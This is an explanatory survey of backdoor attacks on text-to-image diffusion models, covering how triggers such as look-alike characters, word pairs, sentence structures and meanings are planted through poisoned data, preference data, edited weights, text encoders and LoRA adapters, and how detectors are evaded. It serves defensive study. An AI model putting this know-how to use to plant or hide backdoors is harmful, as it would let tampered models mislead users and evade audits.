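# Backdoors in text-to-image diffusion models whose triggers are not fixed tokens

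## How an image generator reads a prompt, and what a backdoor in it is

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. Many are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image through a series of small corrections, each guided by the prompt. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in the model. The model draws what people ask for unless the prompt meets a condition the attacker chose, called the trigger. It then draws what the attacker wants, called the target. In early attacks, the trigger was a particular character, word or phrase. Newer attacks use conditions that no list of suspicious strings can capture, such as a sentence structure or a meaning.

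### From noise to image

To train a diffusion model, the trainer mixes a known amount of random noise into a picture and has a neural network estimate that noise. After training on very many pictures, at noise levels from light grain to pure static, the network is good at telling noise from picture. To generate an image, the program starts with pure static, has the network estimate the noise in it, removes part of that estimate, and repeats the process, often 25 to 50 times, until a clean image remains. Each run begins from fresh static, so one prompt can produce many different pictures, and researchers need hundreds of them to support a claim about how a model behaves.

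Stable Diffusion, the openly released model used in most of the backdoor research, does all its noising and denoising on a compressed form of the image called the latent. One network compresses an image into the latent, a much smaller grid of numbers, and a second network expands the latent back into an image. Together the two networks are called an autoencoder. Working on the smaller grid instead of on pixels saves a great deal of computation. Robin Rombach and colleagues introduced this arrangement in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021).

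The training goal fits on one line. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, give it as the average of

‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε‖²

Here ε is the noise added during training, z_t is the noisy latent at step t, c is the prompt in numerical form, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of ε. Training minimizes the squared difference between ε and ε_θ. Whoever controls the pictures, the captions or this formula therefore controls what the network learns to associate with which words.

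At each step of generation, the program usually makes two estimates, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference between them by a chosen factor. This lets a short caption dominate a whole image. It also strengthens a planted association, because the program cannot distinguish it from a legitimate one.

### From words to vectors

A separate network, the text encoder, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The denoising network receives these vectors instead of the text. In Stable Diffusion, the encoder comes from CLIP, a system that learned to match images with their captions, so its vectors reflect how words are depicted in images. The vectors also depend on context, so "bat" has a different vector next to "cave" than next to "baseball".

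Two properties of this step matter for security. The encoder works on character codes, not shapes, so a Latin o and a Cyrillic o, which look the same on a screen, enter it as different symbols. People also rarely retrain the encoder. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, point out that most applications use a pre-trained one unchanged, so any tampering remains. Some later systems have more than one encoder. The larger version of Stable Diffusion in *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) has two text encoders.

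### How the vectors steer the picture

The text vectors enter the denoising network through cross-attention layers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, set out the standard operation, which is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, the queries, is a table with one row for each position in the half-formed image. K, the keys, and V, the values, each have one row for each token of the prompt. The layer multiplies the text encoder's output by one matrix of learned weights to get K and by another to get V, and these two are called the projection matrices. The product QKᵀ, where ᵀ means that K's rows are turned into columns, holds a score for every pairing of an image position with a token. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of the query and key vectors, stops the scores from growing merely because the vectors are long. Softmax turns the scores at each position into positive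 weights that add up to one. Multiplying by V then gives each position a weighted average of the tokens' values.

Suppose the prompt is "red cat sleeping", and at one position in the latent image the scaled scores are 2 for "cat", 1 for "red" and 0 for "sleeping". Softmax turns these into weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%, so about two thirds of what that position takes from the text comes from the value row for "cat". A position in the background would have different scores and therefore a different mixture. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024), a survey of image generators, calls this a "soft alignment" between the latent image and the prompt.

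Roughly, the keys determine where in the image a word acts, and the values determine what it contributes there. A token's attention map is its weights across all positions, laid out in the shape of the image. For an ordinary prompt, the maps differ from word to word. For example, the map for "cat" is bright where the cat is.

### Backdoor, trigger and target

*EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines the attacker's aim by comparison with a clean model. Given a prompt that contains the trigger, the tampered model should produce the image that the clean model would produce if the target replaced the trigger. In the paper's main test, the trigger was "beautiful cat" and the target was a zebra, so "a photo of a beautiful cat" produced a photo of a zebra.

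A backdoor must also leave the model's other behavior unchanged. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, call the two requirements specificity (the trigger reliably works) and utility (without it, the model performs as well as a clean one). They imagine a user who downloads a model, measures its general image quality and accepts it if the score is good enough. A competent backdoor is designed to pass that check, so a good score is very weak evidence that a model is safe.

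Targets vary in how much of the image they change. Struppek and colleagues distinguish targets that replace the whole image, regardless of the rest of the prompt, from targets that change a single attribute, such as the style. Zhai and colleagues tested targets that add a small patch of pixels, swap one object for another, or change the style. How much of the image a target changes affects detection.

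A jailbreak, unlike a backdoor, is a prompt designed to get forbidden content from a model that nobody has tampered with. Struppek and colleagues distinguish more generally between poisoning, which changes a model before or during training, and adversarial inputs, which people craft against a finished model. In principle, a tester can tell a jailbreak from a backdoor's trigger by sending the same prompt to the original, unmodified model, where the jailbreak should still work but the trigger should have no unusual effect.

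Ordinary bias is harder to tell apart from a backdoor, because it is also stored in the weights and also appears in response to particular words. The difference is that nobody chose the bias, which came from the training data. The *Rickrolling* attack grew out of an earlier finding that a single non-Latin character can push an unmodified image generator towards culturally biased pictures, so an odd response to an unusual character does not prove tampering. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy of the originals can settle the matter, if such a copy exists. An attacker may also choose a bias as the target, and then the images alone will not show whether anyone intended them.

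### The measures

Six measures cover most published results. The example below for the false trigger rate is invented. The others come from the *EvilEdit* tests and from *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which ran three detectors against several attacks.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of triggered prompts that yield the target | 475 zebras in 1,000 images from a triggered prompt: 47.5% |
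| False trigger rate | Share of prompts without the full trigger that yield the target anyway | 20 zebras from 1,000 prompts with "cat" but without "beautiful": 2% |
| Detection rate | Share of triggered prompts that a defence flags | 355 flagged out of every 400: 88.75% |
| False alarm rate | Share of harmless prompts that a defence flags | About 96 flagged per 1,000 on a clean model: 9.64% |
| FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) | Distance between the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better | 16.16 for a clean model, 16.29 for the same model with a backdoor |
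| CLIP score | Agreement between a text and an image by CLIP's reckoning, usually times 100; higher is better | 26.33 for a clean model on harmless prompts, 26.31 with a backdoor |

Attack success rates and detection rates are meaningful only alongside a measure of how the model or filter handles clean prompts. A model that draws a zebra for every prompt has a perfect attack success rate, and a filter that blocks every prompt has a perfect detection rate.

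Measuring a backdoor's success also requires a way to decide whether an image shows the target. The *EvilEdit* tests used an image classifier on 1,000 images generated from one short prompt, so the target had to be a category the classifier knew. This works for a target such as a zebra, but much less well for a mood or a slant. Struppek and colleagues thought a plain success rate described a tampered generator's behavior poorly, so they measured similarity between text vectors instead.

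FID has a different limitation, which is that it cannot reflect a trigger absent from the captions used to compute it. Wang and colleagues computed it for *EvilEdit* from images for 10,000 ordinary captions, so it measured how well the model draws ordinary things. The CLIP score on harmless prompts has the same limitation. The CLIP score can also measure the attack if it is used to compare triggered images with the target. The clean model scored 9.98 on that comparison, and the tampered one scored 31.11.

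### Attacks with a fixed token

*Rickrolling the Artist* put the backdoor only in the text encoder. The trigger was typically a look-alike character, such as the Cyrillic o in place of the Latin one. Struppek and colleagues changed the encoder so that it turned any prompt containing the trigger into the vectors for a hidden description, and encoded other prompts almost as before. In their illustration, a request for boats on a lake returned an image of the singer Rick Astley. The attacker needs the clean encoder and some English text, but no images and no knowledge of the victim's system. Inserting one backdoor took less than two minutes.

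In 2023 two groups showed that a backdoor can be planted without changing the encoder. BadT2I, by Zhai and colleagues, instead trains the denoising network on pairs of images and captions to associate the trigger with the altered content. The attacker in this scenario controls the training process, either as a contractor who trains the model for the victim or as the publisher of a ready-made one. This requires much more access than adding a few bad images to a public dataset, although the paper's title mentions data poisoning.

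VillanDiffusion adds a second term to the training objective, so that the network learns both to produce ordinary images from ordinary captions and to produce the target from captions with the trigger. Chou and colleagues covered many kinds of diffusion model in one framework, including some that take no text. They were the first to show that a trigger in the prompt can work without changing the text encoder.

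EvilEdit needs neither data nor training. Wang and colleagues solved directly for new projection matrices for K and V that make the trigger's keys and values match the target's, so the rest of the network processes the two phrases alike. The edit took one second on a single graphics card and changed 2.2% of the denoising network's parameters. At first, "cat" or "beautiful" alone could accidentally set off the backdoor, a risk for every trigger of more than one word. To prevent this, the method had to hold the individual words' projections in place.

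Measurements of how well these attacks work vary with who ran the tests. Wang and colleagues compared EvilEdit with three earlier attacks, including Rickrolling and BadT2I, and Zhang and colleagues later ran all four attacks described here. The clean model had an FID of 16.16 in the earlier comparison and 19.08 in the later one, so FID figures are comparable only within a column.

| Attack | What it alters | Success rate, EvilEdit tests | Success rate, Zhang and colleagues | FID, EvilEdit tests | FID, Zhang and colleagues |
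|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | 98.4% | 97.25% | 17.11 | 72.05 |
| BadT2I | Denoising network, through image-text pairs | 47.5% | 65.50% | 16.52 | 18.34 |
| VillanDiffusion | Denoising network, through the training objective | not tested | 99.50% | not tested | 20.33 |
| EvilEdit | Projection matrices in cross-attention | 100% | 75.75% | 16.29 | 19.11 |

EvilEdit's success rate falls from 100% to about 75% when another team runs it. Rickrolling keeps its success rate, but its image quality goes from almost unaffected to clearly ruined. Such results depend on the trigger, target, prompts and settings, so a claim like "the attack preserves image quality" may be true of one experiment and false of another.

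### Two traces

Attacks of this sort can show up in the model's attention maps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, noticed that when a trigger is present, the maps of the other words come to resemble the trigger's own map. They named this the "Assimilation Phenomenon". For example, the maps for "dog" and "umbrella" highlight different regions in a harmless prompt but look much the same in a triggered one. Their explanation is that the trigger has to suppress what the other words would have contributed to force a particular image regardless of the rest of the prompt.

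They checked this on 3,000 harmless prompts from real users and 3,000 triggered ones, measuring how much each prompt's maps varied around their average. The maps varied less for triggered prompts, but the two groups overlapped considerably, so any cut-off on this simple measure will misclassify some prompts. Rickrolling's prompts differed more from the harmless ones than VillanDiffusion's did.

The other sign is visible in the images, without access to the model's internals. Adding an unrelated phrase to a harmless prompt changes the picture, but if the prompt contains a trigger, the target tends to appear anyway. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains this in causal terms. In a clean model, the picture depends on the whole input. A backdoor lets the trigger produce the target directly, so small changes elsewhere in the input do not affect the result. UFID therefore appends random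 phrases to a prompt, generates an image for each version and measures how similar the images are.

This steadiness depends on the trigger surviving the rewording. Appending words leaves the trigger intact, but changing words within it may break it. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024) uses this as a defence, swapping in synonyms, translations or altered characters to break the trigger string while keeping the prompt's meaning. Guan and colleagues note that their method also assumes that triggered images resemble one another more than clean images do. It works less well when the target itself varies, as they observed with BadT2I.

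Fixed-token attacks do not all leave these traces equally. Zhang and colleagues tested two detectors that use attention maps and one that compares images. The three flagged between 86% and 97% of VillanDiffusion's triggered prompts and between 64% and 89% of Rickrolling's. They flagged 4%, 1% and 4% of EvilEdit's, which is below their rates for prompts on a clean model. The attention-map detectors flagged BadT2I's prompts at about their false-alarm rate, but the image comparison flagged 40.5% of them.

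The traces probably depend on how much of the image the backdoor changes. A fixed token can't explain them, because all four attacks use one. Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion can impose an entire image on any prompt, in which case the other words have no effect. EvilEdit replaces one object with another and leaves the rest of the prompt working as usual, so "on the rooftop" still gives a rooftop. Its attention maps are therefore unlikely to look odd, and its images still change when the surroundings in the prompt change.

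A trigger that is not a fixed string might weaken the traces further. If the condition is spread over a whole sentence, no single token has to produce the target, so no single token's map has to dominate the others. Rewording the prompt also becomes a less effective test. If the trigger is a sentence structure, adding a phrase or changing the word order can break it. The target then disappears and the picture changes, as it would with a harmless prompt. If the trigger is a meaning, a paraphrase keeps it active, but paraphrasing a harmless prompt also gives much the same picture, so a stable picture no longer distinguishes the triggered prompt.

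The encoder itself provides some evidence for that last point. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven wordings of one meaning and found that their vectors lie close together in a clean model, and closer still after the projection into V. If a backdoor responds to a region of that space, a defender has no trigger string to search for. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li and colleagues) reports that existing prompt detectors do markedly worse on an attack triggered by sentence structure than on attacks with explicit triggers.

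The unfixed trigger may not be the only reason detectors miss these attacks, though. Chen and colleagues also had their target contain several related things, because a single object tends to produce similar attention maps. The attack that Li and colleagues used as their hard case included extra training to make its attention maps resemble those of harmless prompts. A miss may therefore be due to the trigger, the more varied target or the deliberate disguise, and the detection rate alone is not enough to tell which.

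## What the attacker must be able to touch, and who sets off the trigger

Every published backdoor has a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what the defender can see. Two attacks with the same success rate pose very different risks if one requires only some pictures on a website and the other requires control of the finished weights. A threat model should also include how the trigger gets into a prompt. This largely determines who gets hurt, but some papers cover it in no more than a sentence or two.

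### Data, insiders and whole models

An attacker with very little access can still contribute data. *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) lists four ways to get tampered samples into a model's training. An insider can slip them into the developer's dataset, or the company that runs the service can add them itself. An outsider can fine-tune an open model (continue its training on a small new dataset) and publish the result, or can put the samples on the web for a developer's crawler to collect. The attacker has to know which type of model the samples are for, to test the attack beforehand, but needs no access to the training pipeline.

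The experiments support some of these scenarios better than others. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on datasets they assembled themselves, as the publisher of a tampered model would. Poisoned samples that a crawler picked up would be mixed with millions of other people's pictures, and fine-tuning on a small, purpose-made dataset can't show whether a backdoor survives that much dilution.

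Small shared datasets avoid the problem. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) imagine an attacker who adds a company's logo to an attractive set of images and uploads the set to a sharing site. The victim downloads it and trains a model on it, so the attacker never touches the victim's weights. Jang and colleagues consider this more practical than tampering with weights, because people now fine-tune open models on their own servers.

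Many recent generators are also trained at a later stage with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose the better of two images and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, poisoned this stage with success rates of up to 96.88%. One kind of attacker they studied supplies both the image pairs and the choices between them, and doesn't need to know anything about the model's weights. The other supplies only the pairs, as any contributor to a crowdsourcing platform might, and leaves the choices to honest annotators, but must know which openly available image network the trainer uses to process the images. Duan and colleagues call access to the annotation workforce "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact".

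Their survey of 14 popular generators suggests that this route matters more than it used to. No model released before May 2025 reported using RLHF, but every model with a public technical report since August 2025 did. They also found that clean RLHF gradually weakened a backdoor planted at an earlier stage. But the prompts in that clean training contained the trigger word, so a trainer who doesn't know the trigger can't count on the same effect.

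An attacker who publishes a whole model controls everything about it. BadT2I assumes this kind of attacker, as does *Personalization as a Shortcut*, by Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2024). Personalization teaches a model a new object from a handful of pictures, and they used it to teach a model that "beautiful car" means a particular dog. *EmoAttack* (2024) fine-tunes a model so that emotional words produce negative content, and *Trigger without Trace* (2025) similarly uses a sentence structure as the trigger. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) points out that several contributors often adapt a published model in turn. Someone who downloads the latest version is therefore trusting everyone who has worked on it.

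Other attackers edit the weights directly. EvilEdit does this, and so does SemBD, the attack by Chen and colleagues that responds to a meaning. SemBD's threat model is white-box, meaning that the attacker can read and change the model's parameters, in particular the projection matrices in cross-attention. Anyone who downloads an open model has that access to their own copy. Getting other people to use the altered copy is harder. An edited model looks the same to the victim as a fine-tuned one, since both arrive as a file of weights.

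### Supplying only a part

Image generators are modular, so an attacker may need to supply only one component, which in the Rickrolling attack is the text encoder. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could spread it through a web address that resembles a trusted one, or through a malicious code repository recommended in a tutorial.

Newer generators have several text encoders, and the clean ones might outweigh a tampered one. Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tuning Just Enough* on Stable Diffusion 3, which has three encoders: CLIP-L, the larger CLIP-G, and the much larger language model T5-XXL. They used the Rickrolling method to plant a backdoor in each encoder separately, with a Cyrillic o as the trigger. They then tested all seven combinations with at least one tampered encoder to find the smallest sets that worked about as well as tampering with all three.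 Finally, they repeated the attack on those sets using small add-on weights instead of full retraining.

| Target | Encoders the attacker had to alter | Success with full retraining | Success with add-on weights | Add-on weights as a share of all encoder parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole image | All three | 97.8% | 99% | 0.2% |
| Replace one object | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% | 0.11% |
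| Change the style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% | 0.14% |
| Change an action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 77% | 0.14% |

For the whole-image target, altering only the two CLIP encoders gave 70%. The result for changing an action, such as turning "pointing" into physical contact, stayed at 76% even with all three encoders altered, perhaps because the denoising network also helps decide how figures interact. The whole-image and style tests used only 50 captions, so differences of a point or two mean little. Although T5-XXL holds about 85% of the encoder parameters, using a trusted copy of it does not protect against a backdoor that swaps an object or changes the style.

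*Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2024) splits a backdoor between the text encoder and the denoising network. The altered encoder converts the trigger into an unusual signal in the text vectors, and the altered denoising network draws the target when it receives that signal. The attack needs both altered parts, because an ordinary encoder doesn't produce the signal and an ordinary denoising network hasn't learned to respond to it. The victim is a developer who downloads both parts, such as an encoder for a certain language and a denoising network for a certain style, and combines them into a custom generator.

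Jiang and colleagues tested two triggers, a look-alike character and a specific word, with a Van Gogh style as one of the targets. When both the encoder and the denoising network were altered, the style appeared for 94.24% and 93.85% of triggered prompts. When only the denoising network was altered, it appeared for 4.87% and 8.61%. Some of these remaining cases may be errors by the image classifier, which was a little over 98% accurate. They report that pairing an altered encoder with a clean denoising network led to the same conclusion.

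This design reaches fewer victims, since each must choose both parts, but it lets the attacker target developers who want that particular pair. A developer who tests each downloaded part with a trusted counterpart will see nothing wrong, so the test has to cover the assembled system. Comparing weights with the originals helps less than usual, because customized parts are supposed to differ.

### The adapter case

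Adapters fit especially well with how people now share models. The most common type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The trainer distributes two thin matrices, B and A, instead of a changed copy of a weight matrix W, and the user's program computes W + BA. A 768 × 768 matrix W contains 589,824 numbers. At rank 8, B is 768 × 8 and A is 8 × 768, so together they contain 12,288. The files are small, and people often load several at once to combine an object with a style.

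In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) hid a backdoor in an adapter of this kind, an attack they called MasqLoRA. The victim's base model is clean. The adapter works as described, such as by drawing a certain car well, until the user adds a common adjective to the adapter's keyword. In the main test, "car" produced a car, but "cool car" produced a cat, a dog or a plane, depending on the version.

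Simply training an adapter on tampered examples succeeded only 5.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL. "Car" and "cool car" have similar vectors, and an adapter has too little capacity to learn sharply different responses to them. MasqLoRA therefore also moves the trigger's text vector towards the target's. This raised the success rates to 99.8% and 99.6%, as judged by a commercial AI model on 5,000 triggered images for each of the three targets. When triggered, adapters disguised as art styles produced violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing target images 75% to 88% of the time.

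Lyu and colleagues also tested what happens when a user loads several adapters. With four, the object backdoor's success rate fell from 99.8% to 91.6% and the style backdoor's from 81.4% to 65.5%. Images also matched ordinary prompts less closely, with the CLIP score falling from 30.6 to 23.4 in the style test, which an attentive user might notice. All the stacked adapters were MasqLoRA ones, so the test doesn't cover the more common situation of one bad adapter among several harmless ones from other people.

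An attacker can also add a separate module. In *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) placed one after the text encoder. It shifts every prompt's vectors towards a chosen bias, without a trigger. The attacker needs neither the generator's weights nor the users' prompts, but someone must install the module. The researchers suggest this could be an insider, a service provider, or someone who publishes a modified model.

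The table arranges these routes roughly from contributing data to supplying finished components.

| What the attacker touches | What the attacker must know or have | What the victim must do | Attacks that assume it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples on the web or in a shared dataset | For a targeted trigger, the type of model; no access to the training pipeline | Collect the samples and train on them | Naseh and colleagues; Jang and colleagues |
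| Human preference data | Control of the verdicts, or knowledge of the trainer's image network | Train on preferences from outside contributors | Duan and colleagues |
| The developer's data or training, from inside | A job, a training contract or ownership of the service | Use the resulting model or service | Naseh and colleagues; BadT2I by Zhai and colleagues |
| A whole model, through fine-tuning | An open model and suitable training examples | Download and run the altered model | BadT2I; Huang and colleagues on personalization; *EmoAttack*; *Trigger without Trace*; *Awakening the Hydra* |
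| A whole model, through direct editing | An open model; no images | Download and run the altered model | EvilEdit; SemBD by Chen and colleagues |
| One or more text encoders | The clean encoders and some text; no knowledge of the victim's system | Install the altered encoders | Rickrolling by Struppek and colleagues; the Stable Diffusion 3 attack by Chen and colleagues |
| An encoder and a denoising network, separately | Control over the training of both | Combine the two | Jiang and colleagues |
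| An adapter | The public base model and a small set of images | Load the adapter onto a clean model | MasqLoRA by Lyu and colleagues |
| A module behind the encoder | The encoder's vectors; neither the generator's weights nor the users' prompts | Use a model or service that contains the module | The bias module by Huang and colleagues |

### Who types the trigger

Hardly anyone types a Cyrillic o into an English word by accident, so an attack with such a trigger also needs a way to alter the text that reaches the model. Struppek and colleagues propose a malicious prompt tool, modelled on existing services that improve prompts by swapping words or adding keywords. Chen and colleagues, in their Stable Diffusion 3 study, say that users often copy prompts from strangers. Attackers could also type the trigger themselves. On a private copy this harms nobody else, but on a public service it could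 produce an offensive image that the attacker then blames on the provider.

The second foothold is hard to get, but it lets the attacker choose when the backdoor fires and against whom. The target output can be blatant because few people will see it. Ordinary testing is also unlikely to hit the trigger.

*TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) argues that a related family of attacks, which hide the trigger in the random noise from which generation starts, has little practical value. Their reported success rates are near 100%, but the attacker can't choose the noise on a victim's machine. The paper's own attack doesn't require anyone to deliver a trigger. The tampered model produces malicious images at a rate the attacker has set, and the victim, who uses the model to create extra training data, passes them on to another system. The objection about delivery applies less strongly to text triggers, since prompts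 do circulate, but a success rate still measures only what happens after the trigger has arrived.

When the trigger is an ordinary phrase, the attacker doesn't need to insert it into prompts, because innocent users will type it themselves. Naseh and colleagues chose pairs of common words for this reason, combining a noun with a verb or an adjective. In one of their examples, a request for a president writing a letter produces a bald president in a red tie. The picture matches the request, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. Duan and colleagues also chose everyday phrases, such as "CEO" with baldness as the target.

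The backdoor can also harm someone other than the person typing the prompt. In a scenario from the 2023 version of *Personalization as a Shortcut*, a company downloads a poisoned model, teaches it to draw the company's shovels and passes it on to participants, who find that it always draws Black miners. The attacker can then accuse the company of discrimination. The attacker needs no access to the company's systems or to anyone's prompts.

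With an everyday trigger, though, the attacker can't control when the backdoor fires or whom it affects. Suppose a phrase occurs in one prompt in 10,000. A service that handles a million prompts a day would receive it about 100 times daily, with no further effort by the attacker. A tester who tried 1,000 random prompts from the same service would have about a 10% chance of seeing the phrase at least once. A more common phrase would reach more people, but testers would also be likely to find it sooner. The target therefore has to be something people overlook. Users would soon report a zebra in place of a cat, but they might not report a brand of shirt or a gloomier face.

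SemBD's trigger is a complete scene, made up of a subject, an action, an object and a setting. Chen and colleagues added a constraint to keep the backdoor dormant when part of the scene is missing. An unsuspecting user can set it off with any of several wordings, but only by asking for the whole scene. This gives the attacker more precision than a word-pair trigger, but users will usually request the whole scene less often than they use two common words together. SemBD's attacker must tamper with the weights, whereas Naseh and colleagues' attacker may only need to supply samples. SemBD's threat model also includes indirect harm from people reusing or redistributing the generated images.

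A service provider can target users precisely without any trigger. Huang and colleagues describe a provider that applies their bias module only to requests from chosen internet addresses and serves normal images to everyone else, which requires control of the service.

### What the defender can see

Defences also assume some level of access to the model, and a defender without it can't use them, however good their detection rate. They differ mainly in whether the defender must be able to read the model's internal values. Detectors based on attention maps need this access. UFID, which compares images from reworded prompts, needs only the model's outputs, and so does *BlackMirror* (2026), which checks for mismatches between what a prompt asks for and what the image shows.

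Defenders also differ in what clean material they have. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender can read the model's weights and has a limited set of harmless prompts, which is true of almost anyone who downloads a model. A clean copy of the model is much harder to find if the download is a customized version that exists nowhere else.

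Assumptions about what the defender already knows are the easiest to miss. *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) repairs a model without a clean copy of it or the original training data, but the defender must know at least part of the trigger phrase. It is unclear what knowing part of the trigger would mean when the trigger is a sentence structure or a meaning. Naseh and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that remove an unwanted concept from a model, because the defender must already know which bias to remove.

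For adapters, the defender has an unusual advantage because the clean reference is the base model without the adapter. Lyu and colleagues propose measuring the similarity of pairs such as "car" and "cool car" before and after loading the adapter. A harmless adapter changes the similarity slightly, while their backdoored one reduced it sharply. They demonstrated this on a trigger they already knew, whereas a real auditor would have to search for it. That search may be manageable because an adapter's main concept is advertised. Trying 1,000 adjectives with one advertised noun takes 1,000 comparisons, but trying them with 10,000 nouns in a complete model takes 10 million. The search would miss triggers that are not adjective-noun pairs.

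### Downloaded models and closed services

Most published threat models fit the way people get image generators. Training one from scratch is too expensive for nearly everyone, so people download models, encoders and adapters from sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai. According to Lyu and colleagues, a single popular adapter can be downloaded hundreds of thousands or even millions of times, and the main platforms generally have no dedicated checks for backdoors in adapters. The research shows that a backdoor works once someone has installed it, but the papers rely mostly on people's general habits to argue how many would install a given tampered file.

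Triggers made of ordinary words are the more realistic concern for someone who runs a downloaded model on their own prompts. Rare-character triggers become a realistic concern if that person pastes in other people's prompts or uses a tool that rewrites their prompts. They can at least read the weights, remove an adapter, or replace an encoder with a copy from its original publisher.

An outsider cannot swap an encoder or edit the weights in a closed commercial service. A backdoor could still enter through web data, preference data, an insider, or a tampered component that the company installed itself, or the company could plant one deliberately. The company can inspect everything, so white-box defences suit it. Its customers see only prompts and images, and one customer's tests may not reveal what another customer receives. They also may not know which routes exist. For example, the survey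 by Duan and colleagues found no clear indication of whether four recent models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, were trained with RLHF.

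## Everyday word combinations and sentence structures as triggers

Naseh and colleagues chose pairs of everyday words, such as "president" and "writing", as composite triggers. A composite trigger consists of two or more ordinary words that activate the backdoor only when they appear in the same prompt. The words can be in any order, with other words between them. The USENIX Security version of the work, *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2025), draws on more than 200,000 generated images and hundreds of fine-tuned models.

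### Two ordinary words

This attack targets a feature that the prompt leaves open. "A doctor reading a book" doesn't specify the doctor's age, sex or skin colour, or what the room looks like. The model has to supply these details, and the backdoor changes them, but the image still shows a doctor reading a book. Naseh and colleagues suggest that an advertiser could put a Nike T-shirt on every boy who is eating, or that a propagandist could make every student who is reading look sad. They measured six combinations of trigger and target, including a professor who is always female and an Einstein who wears a top hat.

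The training data has to teach the model that neither word alone is the trigger. If every caption with "doctor" in the attacker's samples also contains "reading", and every picture shows the target, then "doctor" predicts the target as well as the pair does, and the model may respond to "doctor" alone. Naseh and colleagues therefore added clean samples, whose captions contain only one of the two words and whose pictures lack the target, so that only the combination predicts the target. The clean samples serve the same purpose as EvilEdit's constraint on the single words "beautiful" and "cat".

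Adding more clean samples reduced the number of biased images from prompts with only one trigger word. Adding more poisoned samples strengthened the bias for prompts with both trigger words and, more slowly, for prompts with only one. A stronger backdoor therefore tends to be easier to set off by accident, unless the attacker also adds clean samples.

Naseh and colleagues first tested each combination by generating 1,000 images from a single short prompt. On average, about 94% of the images showed the target. They then ran a more realistic test with 6,000 images per condition, 20 from each of 300 prompts of varying length. The average for prompts with both trigger words fell to 63%. Success rates measured on a single short prompt, as in the EvilEdit tests, may therefore be much higher than users would experience.

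A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, labelled each image by whether it showed the target. On 500 images from the skin-colour test, its labels matched those of human judges 97.6% of the time. For the top hat, they matched on only 90.4% of images, but the model and the judges both produced an overall rate of 73.4% because the disagreements cancelled out. The overall rate was therefore more reliable than the label on any one image.

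The table shows the share of images with the target in the realistic test. Each cell gives the figure for the backdoored model, followed by the figure for a clean model in brackets. The first three rows are for SDXL, and the others are for Stable Diffusion 2.

| Trigger words | Target | Both words | One word (average) | Neither word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "president", "writing" | Bald president in a red tie | 64.6% (12.0%) | 9.8% (4.4%) | 0% (0%) |
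| "Chinese", "eating" | Old person | 68.8% (43.9%) | 36.2% (27.6%) | 14.1% (12.2%) |
| "professor", "cinematic" | Female professor | 68.5% (8.6%) | 48.8% (15.3%) | 7.0% (6.4%) |
| "president", "writing" | Yellow wall | 50.2% (13.5%) | 21.7% (19.9%) | 6.8% (6.8%) |
| "doctor", "reading" | Dark-skinned doctor | 80.8% (18.2%) | 32.6% (13.2%) | 7.7% (7.3%) |
| "Einstein", "writing" | Einstein in a top hat | 47.4% (6.9%) | 9.9% (6.6%) | 4.5% (3.5%) |

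Comparison with a clean model matters more here than for a target like a zebra, because clean models also draw old people and dark-skinned doctors. The success rate for "Chinese" and "eating" was 68.8%, comparable to the others, but the clean model already drew an old person 43.9% of the time, so the backdoor added about 25 percentage points. It added more than 62 percentage points for "doctor" and "reading".

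The images still matched their prompts, so neither a user nor an automatic comparison of prompt and image would find anything missing. With both trigger words present, the CLIP score was 20.1 for the backdoored "doctor" model and 20.2 for the clean model. For the bald president backdoor, the scores were 19.7 and 19.8.

The middle column of the table shows how much the backdoor leaks when only one trigger word is present. The leak is negligible for the yellow wall but large for the female professor, at 48.8% against 15.3%. Naseh and colleagues attribute this to prompts containing only "professor" and list it as a limitation of the attack. The leak is useful to defenders because someone who never tries both words together could still notice that the model now depicts professors mostly as women.

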